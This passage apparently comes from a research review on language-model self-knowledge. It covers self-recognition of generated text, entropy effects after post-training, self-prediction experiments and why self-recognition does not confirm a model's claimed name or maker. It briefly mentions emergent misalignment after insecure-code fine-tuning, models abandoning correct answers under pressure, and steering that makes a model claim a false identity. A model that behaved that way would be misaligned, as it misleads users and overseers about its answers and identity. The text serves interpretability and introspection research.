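A knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, falls between these cases. The developer knows the date, and the model has some evidence of it, because it can answer questions about events before the cutoff but not after it. That evidence is imprecise, because people keep writing about any month for years, so the last few months before the cutoff are thinly covered. In the experiment with false identities, models changed their claimed cutoffs to match the name they were given, although their training data was the same. They seem to have given a date associated with the name instead of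 one based on what they could recall. A claimed cutoff can be tested by asking the model about dated events and seeing where its accuracy falls. The base model can help, because it learned about those events from the same pretraining text.

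## Experiments on whether tuned models recognise themselves

A chat model learns its name from examples that its developer wrote. Post-training could also teach it things about itself that nobody wrote down, such as how it phrases a summary. The base model would lack this information, because the assistant didn't exist during pretraining. If a tuned model is more confident than its base version that it wrote a text, and is usually right, the extra confidence reflects something it has learned. Researchers have tested for this by asking models to recognise their own writing and predict their own behaviour.

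### Telling its own text from human text

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested the tuned and base versions of Llama 3 8B on four collections of about 1,000 texts each. Three collections were mostly summaries of news or Wikipedia articles, and the fourth was continuations of passages from sources such as Reddit. In one design, they showed the model its own text next to someone else's and asked which one it had written. In the other, they showed it one text at a time and asked whether it was the author, with "Yes" or "No" as the possible answers. The model scored a point if "Yes" was more probable after its own text than after the human-written one, so guessing would score 50%.

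The table gives the results of the one-text design. The last column shows how often the tuned model's own text had lower perplexity than the human text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it is low for predictable text.

| Texts | Tuned model | Base model | Own text more predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN) | 57.2% | 50.0% | 80% |
| News summaries (XSum) | 61.0% | 50.3% | 54% |
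| Wikipedia answers (Dolly) | 52.3% | 49.5% | 64% |
| Continuations (SAD) | 65.8% | 48.5% | 99% |

The tuned model beat chance on three of the four collections, and the base model on none. Even at its best, the tuned model got about one comparison in three wrong. On the continuations, it would have been right 99% of the time if it had always chosen the more predictable text as its own, so it was evidently not using that rule. In the two-text design, the correlation between relative perplexity and the model's choices was never above 0.16.

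The tuned model may have recognised the style of chat assistants in general more than its own. In the two-text design, it could distinguish its summaries from those of other AI models, but partly by their length. After Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed the texts to equal length, it lost most of this ability but could still distinguish its own text from human text. The base model's failure may not mean that it couldn't recognise its own text, since base models are generally worse at answering questions about a text.

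The researchers then looked for the source of the tuned model's answers and found a direction in its hidden states that was more active for its own text than for human text. The base model showed the same difference, but the activity correlated with the answer only in the tuned model. Removing the direction cut the tuned model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to a new answer, much as it did with the feature for unfamiliar names.

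### Authorship claims by a larger model

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports a similar test on Llama 3.1 70B. The tuned model read one-sentence news summaries, about 30 from each source, and judged whether the author was "Me" or "Someone else". The probability of "Me" was about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries, and near zero for human summaries and for famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence. The famous texts are highly predictable to the model because it has memorised them, so predictability alone can't explain which texts it claims as its own here either.

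The model was about as confident that it had written its base model's summaries as that it had written its own. G. suggests that it recognised them as something it could have produced. It has no record of what it wrote in other conversations, so this may be the only kind of judgement it can make. But it is poorly calibrated when such texts are included. In a set with equal numbers of its own and its base model's summaries, it would attribute nearly all of them to itself with a confidence of about 0.87 and be right about half of the time.

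To find out what these claims depend on, G. used system prompts such as "You are a pirate" to have the same model write summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian and a dragon. G. then asked the model, without a character prompt, whether it had written each summary. The probability of it claiming authorship was 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's.

These differences followed the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For a character $p$, the entropy gap is

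$$\Delta H_p = H_{\text{assistant}}(\text{text}_p) - H_p(\text{text}_p),$$

where $H$ is the average entropy as the model reads the summary, first as the assistant and then as the character who wrote it. If the pirate's summary gives 2.0 as the assistant and 1.2 as the pirate, for example, the gap is 0.8. Across the 22 characters, the gap had a correlation of −0.81 with the probability of "Me". The assistant mostly disclaimed texts that were much harder to predict as the assistant than as their author.

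Both terms in this formula come from the tuned model under different prompts. G. also tested whether the base model is the reference for comparison. The tuned model judged the summaries either as the plain assistant or as one of the characters most like it, and the new gap was the base model's entropy for a summary minus the judge's. If the tuned model judges authorship by how much better it predicts a text than its base version does, the base model should be one of the best references, but it ranked between 11th and 19th among 23 possible references, with or without the chat format.

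When the model judged in the role of a very distinctive character, such as the pirate, the plain assistant was among the three best references for seven of the eight characters. The difference between base and tuned predictions is therefore a weak predictor of which texts this model will claim as its own. All of this evidence comes from one model, and most of it is correlational.

### Greater certainty after its own text

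A related effect appears even when the model isn't asked who wrote the text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of the tuned Llama 3.1 70B's predictions on replies to 20 prompts, written by itself and by four other chat models. Its predictions were clearly more certain on its own replies, especially when they appeared in the assistant's turn. The base model showed almost no such difference on the same texts. Each of the other four chat models also had its lowest entropy on its own replies, so Llama's replies weren't simply easier to predict.

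The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. G. and Lindsey also tracked it through the training of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, testing each checkpoint on its own replies. The base model again showed no effect. After SFT, the effect appeared only in the assistant's turn. After DPO, it also appeared in the user's turn and in plain text, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers strengthened it.

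Preference training seems to matter for another form of self-monitoring. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines whether models can report that researchers have artificially added a concept to their hidden states. The base model lacked the circuit for doing this, and experiments on the training stages suggested that preference training, such as DPO, was the critical stage.

Part of the entropy effect arises because, even in the base model, a run of unsurprising tokens makes the next predictions more certain, and text that a model has just generated contains few surprising tokens. In the chat format, the tuned model's entropy falls even after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected. High token confidence late in a reply may therefore result partly from the model conditioning on its own text, whether or not the answer is right. This is another reason to compare base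 and tuned models on immediate answers.

G. and Lindsey found better evidence of self-knowledge when they wrote the start of the model's reply themselves. They asked the tuned Llama to think of a food, began its answer with "Haggis is", and then asked whether someone else had written the opening. In the five topics where the model reliably detected short inserted openings, the probability of a correct report was between 0.56 and 0.99. They then replaced the model's stored representation of the question with one from a request to describe haggis. In four of the five topics, the probability of reporting an inserted opening fell below 0.01, although the visible text hadn't changed. The report must therefore have depended on the stored representation as well as on the words of the reply. It also didn't rely on the entropy signal, which may explain why perplexity predicted authorship claims so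 poorly in the smaller Llama.

### Predicting its own behaviour

In an earlier experiment, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict how it would behave without being told. In *Looking Inward*, they asked models about hypothetical replies, for example what the second letter of their reply would be if asked to name the next animal in a list. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 facts about its own replies, then trained a different model on the same facts. If the facts were all that mattered, the second model should have predicted the first one's behaviour about as well as the first model did.

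| Model whose replies are predicted | Its own accuracy | Other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model did better on itself, so a general difference in ability can't explain the result. The training facts covered only each model's most likely reply, yet Llama's predictions also came closer to the actual frequencies of its replies. On the animal question, their average error fell from 23.0 points to 8.7, compared with 21.3 for GPT-4o's predictions about Llama. After Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude's replies, it predicted its new behaviour more accurately than its old (35.4% compared with 21.7%), without being trained to predict the new replies.

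The advantage was limited to short replies. Models couldn't predict features of a story or film review they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?" (74.5% compared with 76.5%).

Song and colleagues argue that a model may predict itself well only because no other model in the comparison is as similar to it. GPT-4o and Llama differ in training data, size and design. When Song and colleagues compared near-identical models, including base and tuned pairs, they found no sign that a model has special access to its own probabilities. But they didn't train the models to predict themselves, so their result weakens the earlier interpretation without directly refuting it.

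Later experiments also disagree:

- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as that model predicted itself.
- *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models learned to explain their own internal processes better than other models did, even more capable ones. But explanations were also better when the two models were more alike, which fits the argument about similarity.
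- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer was more useful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer. All the other models came from different families, so similarity could explain this result too.

The largest recent test found that tuned models have almost no ability to predict their own broader behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. Across situations, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their measured behaviour. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and using other models' answers about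 themselves gave 0.35. The models' answers seem to reflect reasonably well how AI assistants behave in general, but they capture little of how the models differ from one another.

These results can be consistent, because a model may be able to work out a one-word reply internally and then report its second letter, but it can't do the same for a long conversation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the earlier work a similarly limited interpretation, saying that models predict themselves better because the predictor and the model being predicted have the same learned concepts, and that this doesn't show they are aware of how they process information. There is good evidence that some tuned models have information about their outputs that their base versions lack or don't use, but much weaker evidence that only the model itself can access this information.

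### Why self-recognition doesn't confirm a name

A model that recognises its own writing may be no more reliable when it states who developed it. Binder and colleagues exclude statements such as "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" from their evidence of introspection, because a model probably learns them from fine-tuning data or a prompt. When they trained models to predict their own behaviour, this also brought no general improvement on a broad test of models' knowledge about themselves. GPT-4o scored 0.48 after this training and 0.49 after comparable training that didn't require self-prediction.

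A model can name its own family correctly and still fail to recognise text it wrote. In *Know Thyself?*, ten chat models were each asked which of the ten had written a text. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and at least 94% of their choices were GPT or Claude models. Yet when asked who they were, nine of the ten named their own family correctly every time.

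Training can also damage a model's ability to recognise its own writing but spare its ability to identify itself. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code. Afterwards, it still usually identified itself as a GPT or OpenAI model, but its ability to tell its own summaries from Claude's fell to about chance.

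The smaller Llama provides a more direct test. When Ackerman and Panickssery strengthened the direction associated with authorship claims, the model said that it was Optimus Prime, described in the question as a humanoid robot developed by Tesla. When they reversed the direction, it denied being LLaMA. When they removed the direction, it still answered both questions correctly, as it normally does. The direction can therefore push the model towards claiming an identity, true or false, but the model doesn't need it to identify itself correctly.

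Suppose Northlake trains two copies of a model identically, except that one learns the name "Northlake" and the other "Eastmoor". Both would write in nearly the same style and should recognise their own text equally well, so self-recognition can't show which name is right. To infer its maker from its style, a model would also need information about whose models write that way. Even then the inference could be wrong, as with the Olmo model that called itself Claude after training on Claude's answers.
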